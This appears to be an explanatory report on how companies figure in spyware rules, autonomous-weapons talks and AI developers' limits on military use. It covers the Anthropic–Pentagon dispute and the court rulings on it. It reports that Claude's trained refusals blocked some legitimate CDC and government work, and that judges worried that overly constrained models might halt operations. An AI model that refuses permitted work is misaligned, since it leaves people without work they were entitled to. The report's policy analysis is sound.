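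Governments completed the industry guidelines on November 11, 2026. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) lists their four pillars as compliance with regulations and norms, due diligence, risk management, and monitoring of compliance. The first pillar includes obeying export controls, which companies must already do where such controls exist.

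Due diligence is more demanding, because a spyware vendor's most important decision is whom to supply. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that companies developing, selling or financing these tools should vet their customers and stop sales and support if there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Including financiers matters because investors outnumber vendors on Messieh's map. But the seller judges the risk itself, and loses a customer if it decides the risk is too high.

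To manage risk, companies should set up a process for assessing dangers and restrict access with technical controls such as encryption. Access Now wanted a compulsory "kill switch" that would let a vendor disable its product remotely, but did not get one. At the Paris conference, JD Work of the US National Security Council called technical safeguards impossible and said that bad actors would behave better if they knew "we'll kill them". The Record understood that Work meant this metaphorically.

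Monitoring means tracking who can use a tool and having a system for reporting abuse. This requires a vendor to know something about what its customers do, which an intelligence agency may not want to disclose. Companies need only "consider" remedies for victims.

NSO's record suggests that vendors can cut customers off when they choose to. In documents made public in 2024 during a lawsuit brought by WhatsApp, NSO acknowledged disconnecting ten government customers for misusing Pegasus. Paragon, another Israeli-founded vendor, reportedly ended its contracts with Italy in early 2025, after WhatsApp warned a journalist and activists there about attacks using Paragon's Graphite spyware. Both companies gave up paying customers, but only after the alleged abuse, and both had reputations to protect. Neither case shows how many other suspicious customers the vendor kept.

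The guidelines carry no penalties. Forty-three countries attended the conference, and 14 governments endorsed the text, including Britain, France, the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. At least 13 supporters of the earlier state code did not endorse it, for reasons that remain unclear. The French foreign ministry said that a voluntary code is "not, however, an optional code", because a government that gives its word to its peers has made a commitment. The companies have made no such commitment, and the endorsing governments are supposed to put pressure on them when buying tools and licensing exports.

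No one systematically checks what those governments do, either. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American research institute, told Starks that there is no clear way to track national measures and no real mechanism for reporting on them. Britain and France hold quarterly workshops for supporters of the state code and say they intend to monitor progress. On the scale that Wan and colleagues use for treaties, this arrangement is closest to consultation, which is one step above no oversight.

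### Do the rules make spyware respectable?

Some critics think the process does harm by treating spyware as an ordinary product. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN expert on human rights and counterterrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that it moves governments from denying that they use these tools to "an embrace of use". She thinks the code anticipates and encourages more use. She also says the organizers tend to bring in human rights groups at the last minute, although activists are often the people whose phones governments hack. Diplomats attribute the haste to international demand for quick action.

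The critics are right about the aim of the process. The foreign official at the January discussion said of the market, "We do want that marketplace." The guidelines also leave alone uses that governments consider legitimate for national security or fighting crime. It is harder to show that the process has increased the use of spyware, because more than 80 countries had already bought it before the process was launched.

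The organizers' own interests weaken their case with other countries. James Shires, a cyber policy researcher, told The Record that some developing states find it ironic that Britain and France want to restrict access to these tools "while championing their own spyware industries". He also said governments define national security differently, which allows abuse and makes independent oversight harder. The process does not cover hacking tools that governments build themselves, so a country with strong intelligence agencies gives up less than one that has to buy its tools.

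A related fear is that a company under sanctions, such as NSO, could cite its participation in the process to persuade officials to lift the restrictions or to reassure a bank. Diplomats told Panagiotopoulos that the organizers will not consult companies or individuals that are under sanctions, subject to restrictions for irresponsible conduct, or facing legal proceedings in participating countries. This answers part of the objection, but an excluded company can still advertise that it follows the published guidelines. The exclusion also prevents the organizers from negotiating with some of the vendors whose behavior they most want to change.

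Participants in the January discussion disagreed about this too. One wanted clear punishment for companies that signed up and then ignored the rules. Another thought that the rules "can't be punitive" if they were to bring offenders back. Paulus suggested in The Record that dividing the market into responsible and irresponsible firms could drive some of the irresponsible ones underground. Another participant thought that some of those involved, particularly the United States, would welcome a clear division because it would help them decide where to apply countermeasures.

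The rules do not bind the governments of several countries where vendors operate. Israel, India and Spain do not take part, and Paulus finds Spain's absence striking. A vendor that dislikes the rules can move to one of these countries.

### What sanctions and lawsuits have done

The United States began by penalizing particular companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasts American sanctions, export controls and visa restrictions with the broader principles that Britain and France were developing. In November 2021 the Commerce Department put two Israeli vendors, NSO and Candiru, on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a license to sell them technology. That month the credit rating agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37.

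In March 2023 President Biden barred federal agencies from using commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States, or that foreign governments were likely to misuse. Although not a complete ban, the order meant that vendors could lose sales to US agencies if another customer abused their spyware. The State Department began restricting visas for people involved in spyware abuse in February 2024. A month later the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa, its founder Tal Dilian and others connected with the company.

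A later administration can reverse these measures. In 2024 officials suspended a $2 million contract between Paragon and the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, to review whether it complied with Biden's order. The Trump administration let the contract go ahead in August 2025. That December the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa. The US government has endorsed common standards for the industry after relaxing some of its own pressure on it.

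WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued NSO in a California federal court in October 2019 without waiting for a government to act. It alleged that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to attack about 1,400 users. NSO argued that it had immunity because it worked for foreign governments, but an appeals court rejected that argument. In December 2024 the judge found NSO liable for breaking US computer crime laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $445,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages.

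In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. NSO appealed. The ban may matter more than the damages, since NSO said it threatened the company's existence. Few victims could bring such a case. WhatsApp had the money for years of litigation and evidence from its own servers, and even Apple dropped a similar suit in 2024, partly for fear of revealing how it detects spyware. Paganini (2026) reports in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* that victims in Europe face years of legal battles while governments invoke national security to avoid answering questions.

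These penalties have not stopped the use of Pegasus. The Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto found with high confidence that someone had used it in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. The lab's report, *Targeting Democracy* (2026), also describes a warning from Apple to Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor.

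Several critics of the voluntary approach now want legislation. Amirfar (2026) argues in *Tackling Spyware Abuse* for a binding and enforceable framework. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants governments to set clear limits on use, notify victims and attach binding conditions to their own purchases. The 14 governments that endorsed the guidelines could impose such conditions without waiting for a treaty, by refusing to buy from any vendor that failed to meet them.

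## What part have companies played in talks on autonomous weapons and military AI?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons for more than a decade, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that decide by consensus. Founders of technology companies gave the campaign for limits a lot of publicity in 2017 and 2018, and some companies promised not to build the weapons. Since then, companies have had little visible part in the treaty talks and have worked mostly on voluntary guidance. In November 2026 governments agreed to work on a text until 2028 but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

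### The founders' letter of 2017

A new CCW expert group on autonomous weapons was due to meet for the first time on August 21, 2017. According to IEEE Spectrum, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries published an open letter to coincide with the meeting. The signatories included Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the founders of UBTECH in China and Promobot in Russia. Most of the companies were small, and none was a major arms manufacturer.

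In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders asked governments to prevent an arms race and protect civilians, and offered their engineers' technical advice. They made no promises about their own products. The letter does not contain the word "ban", although Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release called for one. The UN had already canceled the August meeting because a few governments had not paid their contributions.

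### The 2018 pledge and Musk's drone contest

The next appeal did include a promise. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, announced a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories agreed that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and said they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*.

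In *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, Conn (2018) reported for the institute that more than 160 companies and organizations from 36 countries had signed the pledge, along with 2,400 individuals. The signatories included Google DeepMind and the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, but also University College London and several scientific associations, so the figure of 160 overstates how many companies took part.

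The institute defined the weapons narrowly, as systems that identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A company could therefore sell software that recommends targets to a human officer and still keep its promise. The announcement included no outside checks or penalties.

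Musk signed both the letter and the pledge. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, had entered a secretive Pentagon contest to develop software that would turn spoken commands into instructions for drone swarms. The Decoder describes a six-month competition in five phases, with the later ones including target acquisition and eventually engagement. Tangermann's *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* presents the companies' entry as a reversal by Musk.

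It is a reversal in spirit, but it may not break the pledge. A person still makes the final decision if an officer approves each attack by voice, but the drones may choose whom to kill if the officer only tells the swarm to clear an area. The pledge gave nobody the authority to decide which case applies. It is also unclear whether the pledge applied to SpaceX, since Conn lists Musk but not the company among the prominent signatories. A founder can sign a pledge and attract publicity without committing the company to turn down a contract.

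### The robot makers' pledge of 2022

In October 2022, six robot makers made a narrower promise after about a year of discussion among themselves, according to Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022). The six were Open Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath and the Chinese company Unitree. They said they would not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", or the software they developed for advanced robotics, and would not support others in doing so (text printed in Fortune, 2022).

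This pledge was easier to judge than the 2018 one because it did not depend on how much control a human had. A gun on a walking robot would break the pledge even if a soldier aimed it by remote control. But the pledge did not cover machines designed for war from the start. The news report *Boston Dynamics really does not want you to add weapons to its robots* noted that the letter had sizable caveats and focused mostly on unauthorized misuse by the public.

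The companies that signed the 2018 and 2022 pledges did not appoint anyone to check that they kept them, so both pledges belong at the lowest level, no oversight, on the scale that Wan and colleagues use for treaties. The pledges also left armies free to buy from companies that had not signed. Clearpath has been the most consistent participant, since its co-founder Ryan Gariepy signed the 2017 letter and the company joined both later pledges.

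### The REAIM summits

Companies have had easier access to a newer series of meetings, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments run these summits, but companies, academics and campaigners also attend. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in February 2026. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including software that advises commanders or plans supplies.

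The summit in A Coruña, Spain, drew about 1,200 participants and more than 80 delegations. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 states represented signed its final document. Germany signed, but the United States and China did not.

REAIM's *Pathways to Action* invites governments to assess risks before using a system, keep records of who made which decision, and make sure that AI supports human judgment rather than replacing it. Its requests concerning industry are mild. It asks governments to tell their companies about the REAIM principles and to support joint research on making AI secure and reliable. It also invites companies to address the design of the screens and controls through which people use military AI. It does not ask any company to refuse a sale or open its records.

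Some officials at the summit did not want a simple rule about human control either. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defense ministry's chief information officer, said the idea that a human must always trigger a weapon was outdated, even for conventional weapons. He wanted rules that made responsibility clear throughout the chain of command and over the life of a system. Such rules could require more paperwork from suppliers but forbid fewer of their products.

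### Guidance from the Global Commission

The 2023 summit also led to an expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, which the Dutch foreign ministry set up. Two of its members, the AI professors Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh, had backed the 2018 pledge. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) contains the most detailed advice for companies to come out of the summits:

- Developers of general-purpose AI should build safeguards against unlawful uses, and find ways to track whether armed forces are repurposing their systems. Governments could use this information to monitor where the technology ends up.
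- Companies should work with the people who will operate a system from early in its development, and test it in the different conditions where they might use it.
- Staff should have a clear way to raise ethical concerns, including the question of whether the system is necessary.
- Companies should follow existing technical standards for AI and help to write new ones.

Tracking military use would be the most useful of these measures for arms control, but it may be impossible for a model that anyone can download, because the company cannot watch what each user does with it. Ermert notes that the commission's list of military AI systems includes ChatBIT, a Chinese language model based on Llama, which Meta released for download.

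The commission also notes that international law does not make companies directly liable, so its guidance depends on firms' cooperation or on national governments. It suggests that governments require suppliers to show early in the purchasing process how they have reduced risks. This would put more pressure on companies than the advice addressed to them, because a supplier that ignored the requirement could lose the sale. Six governments commented on drafts of the report, but its list of outside commenters includes no technology company.

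### UNIDIR's roundtable and the proposed industry code

Microsoft has been closer to the UN's work. In March 2024 it helped the research institute UNIDIR launch the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. UNIDIR's *RAISE* lists 26 members, six of whom have company affiliations. Two are from Microsoft, and one each is from Hitachi America, Fujitsu's defense business and two smaller firms, Cassi AI and Advai. The other members include defense officials from Kenya and Singapore and researchers from China and Russia, including one from Russia's diplomatic academy.

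The roundtable's members have agreed on six themes for cooperation, including data practices, the human element and managing a system throughout its life. The roundtable has published a policy brief and holds an annual conference in Geneva. But taking part does not commit members to any position, so they can exchange knowledge without settling what a company should refuse to build. The public member list includes nobody from Palantir, Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, although some members have chosen not to be listed.

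At the Spanish summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a more ambitious project, a code for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* explains that companies' decisions about design, data, testing and maintenance affect how reliable a system is and how much harm it may do. The code is meant to give companies a common minimum standard and to help governments decide what to expect of a supplier when they buy AI.

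The guidelines had yet to be written at the launch, according to the project description, although UNIDIR (2026) announced it as though they already existed. Ermert also describes the launch as a go-ahead for developing voluntary measures. At the summit, UNIDIR and the human rights office held a closed meeting with companies, where participants discussed possible misuse and gaps in testing. The project description includes a call for more contributors but no completion date.

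The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. All three already had people in the roundtable, so the list is little evidence that UNIDIR has brought in companies it wasn't already working with. Others have contributed anonymously. UNIDIR says that contributing to the code implies no endorsement and creates no binding commitment.

This may be a reasonable way to get companies to talk frankly, and the drafters need to know how suppliers work. But unless governments make the finished code a condition of their contracts, a supplier that follows it will bear costs that its competitors can avoid. The Pall Mall Process has the same problem with spyware vendors.

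### Who came to the UN exchange in June 2026?

The UN General Assembly had meanwhile begun its own discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In 2025 the secretary-general, António Guterres, published a report based on 49 submissions, 31 from member states and the rest from other contributors, including industry. The assembly then arranged an informal exchange in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026, open to companies as well as governments, academics and campaigners.

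Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta write in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that most of the big technology companies in the field did not actively take part in the talks. Delegates also paid little attention to companies in the official debate, which was mainly about how governments should comply with the laws of war. They hardly discussed regulating suppliers or attaching human rights conditions to contracts. Joris and colleagues, who work for the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, want governments to do both.

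*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend the talks, although American forces had recently used Palantir's Maven system to help identify targets in Iran. Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The talks ended without agreement, though most participants wanted more discussions.

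### What divided the governments

The CCW expert group had a mandate to draw up the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons, legally binding or not, by the end of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe growing support for a two-part plan that would ban autonomous weapons that armies could not use in compliance with the laws of war and restrict the rest.

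Delegates spent much of 2025 debating how to define autonomous weapons. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify possible targets, select one and attack it. They warned that a definition without identification could include guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, Britain and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate requirement might make the definition too narrow. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it, partly because it could exempt weapons that injured people or destroyed property without killing anyone.

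States also disagreed about human control. Most accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. Austria and Pakistan thought existing law implicitly required this control, while the United States called it useful guidance, not a legal requirement.

Engineers could help with some of these questions, for example by explaining whether software identifies and selects a target in separate steps. But Bruun and colleagues conclude that the seemingly technical disputes reflected governments' interests in which weapons an agreement would cover. A briefing from the manufacturer may not change the mind of a government that wants to exclude a weapon from the rules.

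By September 2025, 42 CCW members had said they were ready to move toward negotiations. That December the General Assembly adopted a resolution looking ahead to negotiations by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it, though the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. China abstained.

### The November 2026 outcome

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

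Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a detailed account of how the wording changed behind closed doors:

- Early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to aim for one year.
- By Thursday evening the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
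- On Friday afternoon delegates discussed a "framework protocol" that would mainly set out how existing law applied, with new rules only where appropriate.
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still told governments to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but no longer settled whether it would be binding.
- By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

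Under the final agreement, governments are to draw up an instrument by consensus, with a target date of 2028. They could still make it a binding protocol, but any member could block this.

Accounts differ on who was to blame. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names both the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Løvold, writing for Lex International, a group that campaigned for a treaty, accuses both countries of weakening the text. But Løvold adds that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" at the end, reportedly because its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia.

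Russia therefore seems to have blocked more than the United States did during the conference itself. The United States helped weaken the draft, but because Russia refused negotiations, the United States did not have to decide whether to accept them, and it is hard to know whether it would have.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could view it positively or negatively. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of the year. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, called the mandate "watered-down".

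### Did companies bring knowledge or pressure?

The founders' letter and the 2018 pledge brought some political pressure. They let campaigners say that people who built AI wanted limits on its use, which was harder to dismiss than a similar warning from a peace group. But 26 countries had already announced support for some kind of ban by April 2018, before the pledge. The Russian and American governments also opposed a treaty in 2026, despite the signatures of founders from both countries.

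This pressure had mostly faded by 2026. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, was still criticizing the governments in Geneva, but the accounts by ABC News and Løvold quote no company on the outcome. Firms may have lobbied officials privately on either side, which press reports often miss, but there is no sign that they organized a campaign for a treaty as chemical manufacturers did.

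Companies have supplied some technical knowledge through UNIDIR's roundtable, the closed meeting in Spain and written submissions, but it has gone mainly into voluntary guidance. The available evidence does not link any particular clause in the CCW drafts to a company's advice. Chemical firms, by contrast, opened plants for trial inspections and helped negotiators work out how to protect trade secrets. The AI industry has not offered the CCW anything comparable, and governments have not yet agreed on rules that inspectors could check compliance with.

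Firms do not share a common position. In 2018 Gariepy called the spread of these weapons a "clear and present danger" and hoped governments would put their effort into autonomous systems that made people healthier and safer. Microsoft is helping to write standards for suppliers, which assumes that companies will keep supplying military AI. SpaceX has entered a contest to develop drone software. A company can support rules on testing and record-keeping and still want to keep all of this business.

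Campaigners do not want to rely on companies' goodwill. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use, Tegmark asked lawmakers to write such limits into law so that people's safety would not depend on a company's internal policy. After the November conference, Løvold argued that governments serious about binding rules would have to seek them outside the CCW. They could go to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or negotiate independently, as governments did for the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions. But such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined, so an American supplier could probably still sell autonomous weapons to its own government.

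## Can an AI company keep its own limits on military use?

No treaty restricts autonomous weapons, so an AI developer that wants to keep its models out of them has to rely on its own terms, usually a usage policy that states what customers may not do with a product. Google and OpenAI both relaxed their limits on military work and later signed large Pentagon contracts. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, after journalists exposed what the unit was doing with them. Anthropic refused to drop two limits in February 2026, and the Pentagon excluded its models from military systems. One federal court has since ruled that the government acted illegally, while another has upheld the exclusion under a different law.

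### How a supplier can restrain a customer

A usage policy is part of a contract. If a customer breaks it, the supplier can end the service or sue, but only if it finds out. A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or run separate software that monitors requests and blocks some of them. These technical restraints don't depend on the customer's honesty, though they sometimes block legitimate work. A supplier can also cut off access, which is easy when the model runs on the supplier's servers but may be impossible once a copy is running on the government's own servers.

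A supplier can lose much of its control over a model on a classified network, as Anthropic has with Claude. Anthropic limits use of the commercial version through trained refusals, monitoring software that can intervene, and a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a different arrangement for Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. After delivery, Anthropic cannot change the model or shut it down. It can only train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

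The court therefore called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Nobody outside the government could check whether the Pentagon obeyed it, so it ranks near the bottom of the scale that Wan and colleagues use for treaties.

Trained refusals are harder to ignore. A 2026 opinion from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Refusals can also hinder public servants. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.

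### Google leaves Project Maven, then drops its pledge

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. After the press reported the contract in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter saying Google should not be in the "business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019.

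A week later Google published its AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles. The company also lacked some of the necessary security certifications, so the pledge may have cost it less than the full value of the contract.

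Google's employees got the company to leave the program, but other contractors continued the work for the Pentagon. Palantir now supplies the Maven system that American forces used in Iran.

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google DeepMind had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. The new principles still mention human oversight, international law and human rights, but these terms are much vaguer than a promise not to build weapons. In July 2025 Google received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and in December its Gemini model was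 the first on GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform.

### OpenAI narrows its ban

OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether some useful national security work was allowed, such as a cybersecurity tools project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

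The old rule was easier for an outsider to apply, because they usually needed to know only that the customer was an army, whereas the new rule requires knowing what the army does with the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defenses against drones. In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Both deals would have been hard to reconcile with the old rule.

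### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after months of protests by employees, the company said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its products to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with software on their own servers.

In August *The Guardian*, working with two local news organizations, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a second review, saying it relied on its own business records and did not read the customer's data. The records supported parts of the story, and on September 25 Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

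This is a rare public example of a technology company enforcing its terms against a military customer. Microsoft could act because the data was on its own servers, but it relied on journalists to identify the misuse. The effect on the surveillance may have been small. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data soon after the first article appeared and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

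### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

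The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. The company said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

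Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, the company's leaders said at a December meeting that the military would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports submitted to the court identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro on January 3. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic might disable its software.

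Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. A commander might still reasonably worry about a supplier that asks such questions, or that expects a phone call before granting an exception.

### From refusal to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By an account the government did not dispute, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from military work. Hegseth also mentioned using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude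 without the restrictions.

Amodei wrote in a public statement on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that the technology could not safely handle some uses.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on March 3. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach an agreement, and that week the Pentagon's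 chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's refusal put far more than its original $200 million contract at risk. The company estimated that the full set of measures could eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Anthropic produced these figures for a lawsuit, and a court soon suspended some of the measures. But Hegseth had told Anthropic about the designation before it refused, so it knew that it could lose more than the contract. The chemical companies that turned down the Army in the 1980s gave up very little by comparison.

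### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, which led to separate cases. Jones Walker, a law firm, explains that Anthropic could challenge one designation in an ordinary federal court in California but had to take the other straight to the D.C. Circuit. The laws also define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
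|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest act covered | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Where it applies | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | For Anthropic, August 27, 2026 | For the Pentagon, September 25, 2026 |

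Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them in August. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

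By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was not convinced, partly because officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing the use of its newer model, Mythos. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier.

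The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start, refusing in April to pause the second designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its reasoning that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the problem of having judges manage military purchases during a war. At a May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

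Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. They held that to "manipulate" a product could mean to control how it works, even without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had interrupted government users' work more than once. Anthropic said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority replied that the company shapes each new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever.

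That reply answers only part of Anthropic's argument. The worry that a future version might refuse more tasks is reasonable, but the Pentagon could test for this before installing it. A sudden shutdown during an operation is much less likely if Anthropic cannot reach the deployed model. Still, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

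The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252, but the two courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won contracts, until it rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin noted that the usage limits had also been in place for two years without causing alarm.

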